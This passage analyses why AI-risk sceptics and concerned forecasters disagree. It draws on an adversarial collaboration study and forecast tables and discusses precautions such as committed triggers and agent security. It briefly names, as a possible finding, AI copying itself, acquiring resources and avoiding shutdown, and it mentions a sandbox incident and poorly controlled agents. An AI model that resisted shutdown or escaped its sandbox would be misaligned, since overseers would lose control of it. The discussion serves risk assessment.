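In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the danger of AI and persuaded each other of very little. Some readers suspected that the two groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. So in April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would bring their views closer.

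For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two groups debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants wrote to each other on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's position.

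They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates the most on average. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of the best into ten-minute forecasts and gave four a more thorough treatment.

Views hardly moved:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
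| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this overstates the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

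One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The concerned group's other top questions were mostly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, so more benchmark results are unlikely to settle the disagreement. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

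Arithmetic explains some of this stubbornness, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%. Sceptics' average updates therefore have to be small. The time scale contributed too, because events by 2030 leave another 70 years open. Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant), but sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI, with sceptics at 30% and concerned participants at 40%.

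The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference may not be a matter of taste, because anyone predicting a break with history has more to explain than someone predicting more of the same. Another commenter thought that was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against it. The reply is partly persuasive, but superforecasters earned their records on questions that stayed open for 214 days on average, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to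 questions about 2100.

Both groups underestimated near-term progress in at least one important case. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. The experts were closer, but the institute leaves open how much such results should affect trust in forecasts for 2100.

We shouldn't read too much into a study of 22 people whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. Its question also concerned extinction or collapse, which is a more extreme outcome than a fast takeoff. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. Opponents in other fields change their minds more often. About 34% of the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41%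 said it was complicated. They could usually run a new experiment together, which people arguing about takeoff can't easily do.

### Common errors on both sides

It is a mistake to set a standard of proof without considering the precaution's downsides. People make this mistake when they refuse to act because nobody has proved the danger, and also when they demand a halt because nobody has proved AI safe. Several of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study avoided this mistake. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

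Critics often point out that AI companies profit from hype, which is a good reason to give less weight to what the companies say. But if a company would issue the same warning whether or not there was any danger, the warning is no reason to raise or lower the probability of danger. It also isn't obvious that warnings are profitable. LeCun told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, the companies are speaking against their own interest, which would make them more believable. Sceptics have interests too. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that LeCun predicted a "big bubble explosion" for AI companies while raising $1 billion for a rival approach.

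Shifting definitions cause trouble even among careful people. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him: his claim was that people would probably lose control of AI in that time unless companies slowed down substantially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things that people may mean by "timelines", from the first AI system with some ability to the death of every human. The probabilities that people quote against each other are often about different events:

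| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Median sceptic, 2023 collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant, 2023 collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
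| Erdil, 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | about 20% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | above 50% |
| Mowshowitz, 2026 | AI that can take over AI research in 2027 | somewhat below 50% |

Erdil's 20% and the concerned group's 20% are estimates of different things. Someone could expect an explosion in 2028 and no catastrophe, or the reverse. Sceptics shift definitions too, most often by redefining "real intelligence" as whatever AI can't yet do. Critics can prevent this by writing down the test beforehand and accepting the result.

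A forecast with no deadline, such as "AI will eventually transform everything", can't be proven wrong. Marcus's remark that models "may not improve fast enough" to justify the investment can't be tested either until he says how fast would be enough and by when. Adding a probability isn't sufficient, because a 20% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening. A critic needs to make several forecasts, so that other people can check whether events rated at 20% happen about a fifth of the time.

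Appeals to unpublished evidence are the hardest to judge. Because of Anthropic's redactions, anyone who cites METR's judgement about the cause of the acceleration is asking readers to take it on trust. Critics may reasonably discount that judgement, but they can't reasonably assume that the redacted pages contain no evidence, since METR's staff read them and became more convinced. People who waited for METR's report before changing their forecasts were sensible to do so, though Mowshowitz complains that they should have changed them months earlier, when the companies described their own progress. Outsiders with access are more credible than a company describing itself, even when neither can publish the data.

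### What a sceptic can consistently support

Because the critics doubt different claims, their arguments leave room for different precautions. The table shows what each argument allows, which may be more than the person who makes it would endorse:

| Doubt | Precautions it leaves room for | Precautions it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Language models won't reach general ability | Security standards for AI agents, liability, incident reports | Pacing and a moratorium |
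| Society will adopt AI slowly | Resilience, audits, government monitoring | A moratorium |
| The feedback is too weak for a runaway | Measurements inside AI companies, committed triggers, groundwork for a treaty | A pause now |
| Nobody has made a good case for an explosion | Disclosure, resilience, a trigger that fires if acceleration compounds | Anything justified only by an explosion |

LeCun's account of the Hugging Face incident is a good argument for the first row. If companies can't build a secure sandbox, and such accidents are "totally preventable", somebody should require them to prevent the accidents. Marcus comes close to this argument. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (2026), he calls "rogue AI" just bad software, but sees liability for poorly controlled agents as a major new issue for the companies. Both could support better security without believing in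 takeoff.

Committed triggers, which require a precaution only once specified evidence appears, should appeal most to sceptics. If a critic gives the trigger a 3% chance of firing, including false alarms, the expected cost is 3% of what the precaution would cost today. A sceptic who still refuses should explain whether they object to the trigger's wording, the risk that governments will abuse it, or the precaution itself. Objecting to the precaution itself would mean opposing it even after the evidence had appeared.

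Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a sceptic in supporting more than disclosure. In the earlier example, spending 1% of US GDP once was worthwhile if it cut a risk to everyone's life by a tenth and that risk was above 0.085%. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is just above that threshold. The comparison favours the precaution, because much of the risk sceptics estimate lies decades away and the calculation counts only people alive today. If the spending cut the risk by only a hundredth, the sceptic should oppose it.

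Mowshowitz's advice on planning suits both camps. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. Secure networks and working measurements pass both tests. A pause with a fixed starting date can easily fail the second, since it might use up public patience years before it was needed. Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree on this point.
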